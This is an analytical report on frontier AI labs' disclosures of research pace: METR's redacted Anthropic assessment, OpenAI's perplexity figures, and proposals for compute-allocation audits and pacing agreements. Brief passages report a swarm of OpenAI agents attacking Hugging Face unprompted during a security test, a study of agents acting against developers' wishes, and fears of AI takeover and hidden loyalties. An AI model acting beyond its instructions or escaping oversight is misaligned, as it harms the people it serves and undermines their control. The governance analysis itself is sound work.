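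A company gains little by withholding the figures in the top three rows. Rivals and politicians have also cited these kinds of figures when they reacted, as with Musk's cluster in Memphis and Macron's comparison with Stargate. The developers that draw the most attention for their spending can't easily hide it, because they need investors, power companies and building permits.

A lab that stays silent protects the information in the bottom two rows. For released models, though, its silence probably hides more from the public than from competitors, who can compare a model with their own training runs and guess much better than outsiders can.

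## Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's published perplexity in November 2026

Rivals can see much of a frontier developer's spending and many of its buildings, but not how fast its research is moving or how good its unreleased models are. On 5 November 2026 the evaluator METR published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, after Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. On 22 November OpenAI published a measure of how well its models had learned in pre-training, including an unreleased one. Both companies had considered what competitors would learn from these disclosures.

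### What METR found at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to the AI news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked only from records and interviews, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

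The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

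Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A competitor who knew the exact compute total of every Anthropic model could therefore have missed it. The acceleration becomes visible only when someone compares compute with results, and the most important results came from models outsiders had never used. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone could have been read as showing one jump at the Mythos model and no lasting change in pace.

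### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR was allowed to disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That explanation covers both recipe hazards and race signaling. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, gave a more specific argument, mostly about recipes. In a post on X, which Brinsa cites from an Associated Press report, he accepted that the redactions meant outsiders could check less of METR's work, but called the details commercially sensitive and said competitors could learn from them how to speed up.

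METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. They can be sorted roughly by what a competitor could do with them:

| Material | Published? | Use to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI scores, including unreleased models | Yes | Signal: how fast Anthropic is moving |
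| AI's share of the acceleration, about 80% | Yes | Signal, with a hint about where to invest |
| No obvious bottleneck in the next year | Yes | Signal: more effort should keep paying off |
| Details of bottlenecks | No | Mostly recipe: which problems to solve first |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | No | Signal if they are overall rates, recipe if they are broken down by technique |
| Key intermediate measures | No | Either, depending on the measure |
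| Forecasts for a future model | No | Signal: where the frontier is heading |

McCandlish's argument fits the bottlenecks best. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic kept that conclusion but removed the analysis behind it. A competitor learns from the conclusion that automating research is worth trying, but would have learned from the analysis which obstacles Anthropic had met and perhaps how it overcame them.

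The argument applies poorly to the forecasts. A prediction that the next model will reach a certain score does not help anyone build it, though it could alarm a competitor. Anthropic may have withheld forecasts because of race signaling, or because it was registering shares for sale at the time, and companies doing so usually avoid publishing predictions that investors might rely on.

Anthropic had redacted much less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Evidence that an agent misbehaves embarrasses a company but gives competitors little to copy, so the difference may be that this report concerned danger while the later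 one concerned speed.

### The compute check that Anthropic dropped

The original plan for the assessment included a check of how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny.

Charnock and colleagues warned that publishing a company's compute allocation could spur its rivals. But METR could have checked Anthropic's allocation without publishing it, by asking what share of compute went to safety and reporting only whether the records agreed. Competitors would have learned whether Anthropic had been honest with METR and almost nothing about where the frontier stood. Fear of spurring rivals is therefore a weak reason for dropping the check, though it might be a good reason for redacting the numbers.

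### Taking the evaluator's word

METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers can check the AECI calculation, at least in outline, but not the evidence that persuaded the team that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could share publicly.

METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could reduce its access to companies in future. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

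The companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) gives an example of what secrecy can hide. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate of the speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

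A factor of two matters because of Anthropic's own safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and automated research is a plausible cause. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

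Changing those words would hardly have helped a competitor, because no company would order more chips on learning that Anthropic's speed-up was 1.97 rather than an unspecified number below 2. But the change mattered to regulators and worried citizens, because it was the difference between a company approaching its threshold and one that might have passed it.

### The signal that got through

The redactions left the most provocative finding public. AP (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

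Outsiders could get a long way with that one number. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that make each operation worth more. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add up. Call s the share of normal progress that comes from growing compute. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling overall progress requires the multipliers to improve faster by a factor of

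(2 − s) / (1 − s)

This is 2.5 if compute normally supplies a third of progress and 3 if it supplies half, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widened the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers find multipliers by running experiments, which take both labor and compute. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so finding multipliers two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra guessed that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

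Cotra also argued that the acceleration could feed on itself, and that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. A competitor's board that read the post could conclude that it should give more computing power to AI systems that do research, which is close to the reaction Charnock and colleagues feared from a published shift in compute. Buying a bigger cluster for the next training run would be a less obvious response, since METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

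Competitors may not have learned much, however. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier, and a later card for a Haiku model had put it at about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 followed these estimates and carried more weight because METR had seen the internal data. It still surprised some well-informed people, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

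### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Base models have finished pre-training but have not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) count 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training.

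Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would score zero. Running the formula backwards turns a score into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token:

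| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Best models of 2026 | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |

Lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.80 nats per token raises the geometric mean probability the model assigns to the correct token from 37% to 45%. This gain compounds with every token, so the model assigns a correct 100-token passage a probability about 180 million times higher.

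The timing of the fall attracted the most attention. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the scores and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would have taken five years at the old rate, but takes about eight and a half months at the new one.

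Pachocki also gave a range further down the scale where he expects new capabilities to appear. He wanted developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure and base shared safety standards on it, as a step toward pacing.

OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that the urgency of establishing shared safety measures across the industry outweighed that concern. When OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size in 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons. This time its chief scientist treated the two as opposing considerations and decided that safety was a reason to publish.

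### What a competitor could read in the curve

A log-perplexity score reveals almost nothing about method, because a competitor can't work back from it to the model's design, training data or amount of compute. OpenAI plotted the scores against the models' dates, so readers can see that its base models improved suddenly but not how. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, praised OpenAI's post as rare transparency but wanted to see the scores plotted against training FLOP. That chart would have shown how much of the recent improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods.

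The GPT-4 report's chart of prediction error against relative compute came closer to what Raschka wanted, but even with both charts, a reader could not work out an absolute FLOP figure for any model.

OpenAI published a signal with almost no recipe, and the signal was more about speed than position. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so Google or Anthropic can't run a model on it to see who is ahead. They can see that OpenAI's pre-training began to improve much faster in early 2026, and compare that date with their own records. They can also see that OpenAI has an internal model that scores better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Competitors can test Astra themselves, so they probably learned more from the hollow square marking the internal model on the chart than from any of the released models' scores.

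The chart also encourages competitors to invest in pre-training. Some people had believed that pre-training no longer yielded much, and for years competitors had little public evidence from a leading lab either way. Raschka read the post as support for the view that it still does, and he expected big labs to keep investing in it. GPT-3's results had a similar effect in 2020.

### Tokenizers, code and the shape of the curve

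Critics doubted that the number could serve Pachocki's purpose. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) objected that the score depends on the choice of test text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary, so two equally good models can score differently.

Suppose one tokenizer splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens, and a model's prediction error averages 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. A second tokenizer, with longer tokens, splits the same code into 900 tokens. A second model that predicts the code equally well also has a total error of 900, but its average is 1.00 per token. That difference of 0.10 is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would remove this distortion, because the text has the same number of characters under any tokenizer.

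OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. If the newer tokenizer uses longer tokens, an uncorrected chart would make the later models look worse than they are, which would explain some of the flat stretch between 2023 and 2025.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected more generally that the shape of the curve was a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, and noted that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of held-out data. A bend could also have other causes. A developer that trains on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the dull choices that may still bring gains. A company that builds several releases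 on one old base model will also show a flat line followed by a sudden drop, even if its research advanced steadily. The steep part of the curve also covers only about nine months.

An artifact in the curve matters because competitors react to the curve they see. If OpenAI's pre-training has really improved seven times as fast since February, a competitor that speeds up is at least responding to a real change. If half of the bend came from a change in the data mix, the competitor would be racing against a lead that does not exist, as Britain did in 1909.

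Log-perplexity also doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning models and other work after pre-training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. A competitor following only this number in those years would have thought OpenAI had stalled.

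O'Shei's last objection was that a model's skill at predicting text is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. No one can predict from a perplexity score what an AI agent will do when a user gives it the password to a company's systems. He would rather have developers test agents on tasks and safety behavior in isolated environments.

A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing either, but thought it much better than compute alone because efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration. METR likewise found that compute growth did not explain the speed-up at Anthropic. Perplexity can reflect better methods as well as bigger clusters, provided the methods improve pre-training.

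### Whether anyone followed

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra was glad OpenAI had published the figures and hoped other companies would do the same. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2025 that secrecy about AI progress is unsafe, thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!"

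By 30 November, when Mowshowitz wrote, no other frontier developer had published its own figures in response. He called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, even if nobody could compare the numbers between companies at first, because the changes from one model to the next within a company would be informative enough. He noted that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a specific metric to use instead.

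Eight days is not long for a company to prepare a release of this kind. But following OpenAI would also require Anthropic to reverse a recent decision. METR saw internal data that included pre-training metrics, but it could not describe the key intermediate measures. If those measures included pre-training loss, Anthropic withheld at the start of November the kind of number that OpenAI published near the end of the month.

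A developer that publishes alone also gets less in return. Competitors now know something about OpenAI's pace, but OpenAI has learned nothing about theirs. Pachocki accepted this disadvantage because he expected shared measures to follow, and OpenAI will not get that benefit until another company publishes.

There is also no sign yet that the figures changed a competitor's plans. Even a company that decided on 23 November to train a larger model would need months to arrange the chips. The next annual budgets will come early in 2027, and by then boards will have many other reasons to spend more.

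### The forecast as a signal

Pachocki's window may be the part of the two disclosures most likely to influence a competitor, because it links a published score to a benefit, and boards approve budgets on the basis of benefits. The scores for released models add precision to what anyone can learn by using those models. The internal model's score is new information, but it doesn't show what the model can do.

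At the 2026 rate, OpenAI's log-perplexity falls by 0.05 in about four months, compared with more than two years at the earlier rate. Anyone who knows how far the window lies below the latest model can therefore estimate when OpenAI will reach it. British ministers made the same kind of calculation about German shipyards in 1909.

Competitors have good reasons to discount the forecast. Developers can predict a large run's loss far better than the resulting model's capabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied to the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. OpenAI also has investors and recruits to impress, so an optimistic window serves its commercial interests as well as its safety proposal. The strongest competitors may have unreleased models at a similar level, in which case they already know more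 about the capabilities at that level than they could learn from a forecast. The forecast would then have most influence on companies further behind, and on investors and governments without access to such models.

OpenAI could hardly have made its case without the forecast, though. The only reason to set a limit on pre-training at one score rather than another is a belief about what models become able to do at that score. Without the forecast, the post would have shown competitors how fast OpenAI was moving but given them no reason to slow down with it. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld its forecasts for a future model. That avoided giving competitors a target, but it also deprived regulators and the public of the information that would best help them judge how much time they have.

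## Publishing compute use to support an agreed slowdown

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's perplexity scores partly in the hope that developers would agree on shared limits. Under such an agreement, each developer would want evidence that the others were slowing down too, because rivals in the game models have a reason to cheat if they can hide their progress. A figure that spurs a rival in an open race might therefore reassure that rival under an agreement. Several proposals in 2026 would use compute allocation as this evidence.

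### The calls for pacing

In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). By mid-September the letter had 1,386 signatures, according to a post on a Korean forum for AI developers (PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, 2026).

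That month Anthropic's chief executive made a similar call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

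Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, coordination extends to authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

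Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, but others objected. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. According to Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei throughout the year about China and open-source AI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thought that support for pacing was fragile because no one had settled what it would mean in practice.

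On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The November essay also outlines legislation that would add, among other things, a legal limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors. Parekh reports that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this limit in place internally.

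A government or a competitor would still need some way to tell whether a company had slowed down. Data centers look the same from above either way, and a company can go months without releasing a model while its research speeds up.

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

On 17 September, days after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A year earlier, the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) listed the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors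 could verify immediately or soon, through human audits or software that keeps hard-to-falsify records.

From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Anthropic's reasons for calling this a conservative estimate. The company did not count work that improved both safety and capability, or the compute that runs its safety classifiers (programs that screen for misuse). Safety research also usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute understates the share of effort.

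News accounts disagree about a second figure, 12%. IT之家 and PyTorchKR report that 12% of the compute used in AI-led research went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-led work took 12% of all research compute. More accounts support the first reading, which would mean that AI-led research devoted twice as large a share of its compute to safety as Anthropic's research overall. Under the second reading, a competitor would learn how much research compute Anthropic had already given to AI-led work, which is close to the figure that Charnock and colleagues feared would set off a race. A competitor who relied on EconoTimes could therefore react to something Anthropic may never have disclosed.

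Percentages show a company's priorities without showing its scale. A developer with 10,000 chips and one with a million could both report 6%. Charnock and colleagues recommended such normalized figures for the same reason.

Even so, a published safety share can affect how rivals behave. Suppose a competitor uses 10% of its research compute for safety and assumes that Anthropic, known for its caution, uses more. If Anthropic published a figure of 6%, the competitor's managers might conclude that they could cut back, an example of what Bostrom called a norm hazard. Amodei expects the opposite. He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He is an executive describing his own company's influence, but publishing a safety share would at least let candidates compare employers.

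Anthropic's figure for AI's role in research was probably the more provocative one. Claude, its AI model, led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That rise is a strong sign of speed, but it gives rivals almost no information about how to match it. Anthropic published the figure seven weeks before it redacted most of the evidence in METR's assessment.

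Outsiders can do little to check the 6% figure. Anthropic described its measurements as prototypes, and comparing companies would require a common method and independent verification. PyTorchKR adds that auditors would need Anthropic to publish its definition of each category and would have to rerun the classification on random samples of the records. A single week may also be unrepresentative, because a large training run under way at the time would make safety's share look unusually small.

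### Logging, classifying, publishing and auditing

Two months later, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed a fuller system called verified compute allocation disclosures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes it in four steps.

The company first records every job that runs on its chips, along with the chip type, the hours used and when the job ran. For a research job, it also records the owner, the code and data involved, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer requests, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange is later used for training. It keeps the text of the exchange only if it has not promised the customer to delete it.

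In the second step, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into categories. AI classifiers do some of the sorting and people do the rest. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's July estimate similarly left mixed work out of the safety total. The reporting company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet running.

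The company then publishes the result, for example every two weeks. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with an imaginary company, before and after a slowdown:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer exchanges that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
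| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Before the slowdown, other R&D takes 4 of the company's 68 points of research, or about 6%, the same share that Anthropic reported for safety in July. Afterwards it takes 11 of 30, or 37%.

Each report would also include the company's method, the likely error, and any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had counted as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used, so that readers could judge the classification themselves. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel with penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and moving later to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. Anthropic's finance staff already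 work under that kind of pressure because of the company's S-1.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Companies could still misreport, and Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They believe additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6 points of a company's total compute, a developer that reported using 20% for capabilities could really be using 26%, nearly a third more.

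Sorting compute into capabilities and safety work may be harder than logging it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that regulators could avoid every loophole by counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but the company would then have no way to spend its remaining compute on safety. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and prefer to err toward counting too much as capabilities, while ignoring activities that use little compute. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, even when they disagree about how much a given project helps capabilities.

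### How much a change in the shares would slow research

Compute allocation is worth publishing only if it affects how fast AI improves. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. But experiments also need compute, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this compute was important. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute as well. Allowing for that, he puts AI's own contribution to the acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80%.

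His calculation uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in methods is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If the imaginary company cut its capabilities share from 66% to 20% and kept the same amount of research labor, its progress would fall to

(20 / 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58

of the earlier rate. That is a smaller drop than the cut in compute, because the researchers would choose their experiments more carefully. But much of the research labor is now AI, which also runs on the company's chips. If AI labor shrank by the same proportion as compute, progress would fall to about 30% of the earlier rate.

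In the copy of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to set up a more durable arrangement. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

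In Dean and Larsen's example, a company moves 46 points of compute out of capabilities research, of which 32 go to customers, 7 to safety classifiers and 7 to other research. The think tank IFP proposes that companies move compute and staff out of automated research only when that research crosses a threshold of severe risk, and put them into wider use of AI or into safer research.

A company might be able to get much of the safety benefit of a slowdown without slowing its capabilities research, according to an economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on how dangerous racing at full speed is assumed to be.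 Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research reduces danger. If he is right, the most useful change a company could make is to shift compute from serving customers to safety research while keeping the capabilities share constant. A watchdog that looked only at the capabilities share would miss this change, but a full breakdown of compute use would show it.

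Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has advocated restricting companies' internal use of their new models instead of regulating the share. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare caps with lags of this kind, which would let a company use only models several months old for its AI research. They think caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has longer-term benefits.

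Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that verified disclosures would matter even under a lag. A company could keep its new model out of the research that auditors see and run it on chips that they don't. Auditors therefore have to establish both that the chips they see do what the company says and that there are no others. Lifland makes the same argument about rules that require approval before a large training run. He adds that delaying only training runs would let better methods pile up unused, so progress could jump when a run went ahead. In the meantime, other developers could learn or steal those methods.

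### Opening the research itself

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes much more disclosure than verified percentages. Under its arms control agreement, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither had to fear the other was cutting corners. The central mechanism is "total research transparency", which means, roughly, that everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and scaling curves, and could run any experiment any researcher can run. Model weights (the trained parameters), customer data and a few other sensitive items would stay protected, even from the researchers.

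Cotra (2026) assessed the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice* after helping to run METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR had to show in advance that each question it asked the companies was relevant to the risk it was assessing. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that humans can't read, but it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all of the evidence. New considerations came up when the group could talk to other experts.

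Under total transparency, once outside scientists agreed that some practice was dangerous, they could check who was doing it, without having to know beforehand which facts mattered. The rules could be less precise, because competitors' researchers, who have the best expertise and the strongest motive to look, would notice when a company broke the spirit of the rules. Openness would also make it much harder for a company to build a hidden loyalty to itself into an AI system that governments rely on.

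Cotra calls the plan very difficult because companies would lose almost all of their very valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system using third-party auditors, but warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust AI systems.

The plan accepts the recipe hazard in full to remove the race. Any signatory would learn how to build the leader's best model, though it would still need the chips. The plan could work only if joint limits actually bound the signatories. If the agreement collapsed after a year of open research, the laggards would resume the race knowing everything the leader knew. The bargain in Stafford and Trager's model avoids this because the gap between leader and laggards never closes.

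A developer that published its compute shares would disclose far less. It could also withdraw at any time without having revealed its methods.

### What a rival could work out from the shares

Publishing only the share of compute that goes to each use hides a company's scale only from people who don't know its total, and Anthropic's total is nearly public. At October's market rate for chips, its third-quarter compute bill would cover about 1.6 million H100s running around the clock. If Anthropic divided its compute like the imaginary company, about a million of those would be used for capabilities R&D and about 67,000, or 6% of all research compute, for safety. Analysts would no longer have to guess the split if Anthropic published it every two weeks.

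Google would give away less by publishing the same percentages. Outsiders are so unsure how many chips Google DeepMind has that a 64% share for capabilities research could mean anywhere from 640,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A rule requiring the same disclosure from everyone would therefore reveal the most about the companies whose chip totals outsiders can best estimate.

Two developers that compared their research compute under an agreement might discover that they were level, and in some of the race models that discovery makes rivals less careful. Without an agreement, each could use the figures to work out how much more it needed to spend.

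The figures would also reveal a company that stopped pacing. If a company's capabilities share went back up from 20% to 66%, its rivals could estimate from Greenblatt's equation that its progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast, and they would probably speed up too. The agreement depends on this reaction because, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a signal that can restart the race also deters companies from restarting it.

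Measurement errors make that threat harder to use. Suppose a company under a 20% cap reports 24%, and the method is accurate to within 6 points. Its rivals can't tell whether it cheated or measured badly. If they respond to every excess, they could end the agreement over a mistake. If they ignore anything up to 26%, a company that cheats can use 30% more research compute than an honest one. By Greenblatt's equation, that would make its progress about 13% faster, or up to 30% faster if AI labor grew in proportion. Its advantage would accumulate until rivals reacted.

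More frequent reports would give a cheat less time to break the agreement undetected, but they would also reveal more to competitors. The share of a developer's compute spent on capabilities rises when it starts a large training run and falls when the run ends. A company that published every day would show its rivals when its next model entered training and roughly when it finished. Rivals with an estimate of the company's total compute could also work out the size of the run. Two-week reports would blur these dates, and quarterly ones would hide most of them.

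### Developers outside the agreement

A developer outside the agreement could also read the published figures and learn that the leaders had slowed down, by how much, and how long it might have to catch up.

American companies would worry mainly about China. By Epoch AI's count, about seven times as much AI computing power has gone to the United States as to China since 2022. If American developers cut their capabilities share from 66% to 20% and Chinese developers kept theirs at 66%, the American lead in research compute would fall from about sevenfold to about twofold. The comparison is rough because the count includes chips that no AI developer uses for research, and Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad. It suggests that American developers could slow down a great deal and stay ahead, but by much less.

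Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and weaker models and methods to steal. This argument is stronger the more Chinese progress depends on copying. A laboratory that makes its own advances would lose little, and the published compute figures would show it when and by how much its competitors were slowing down.

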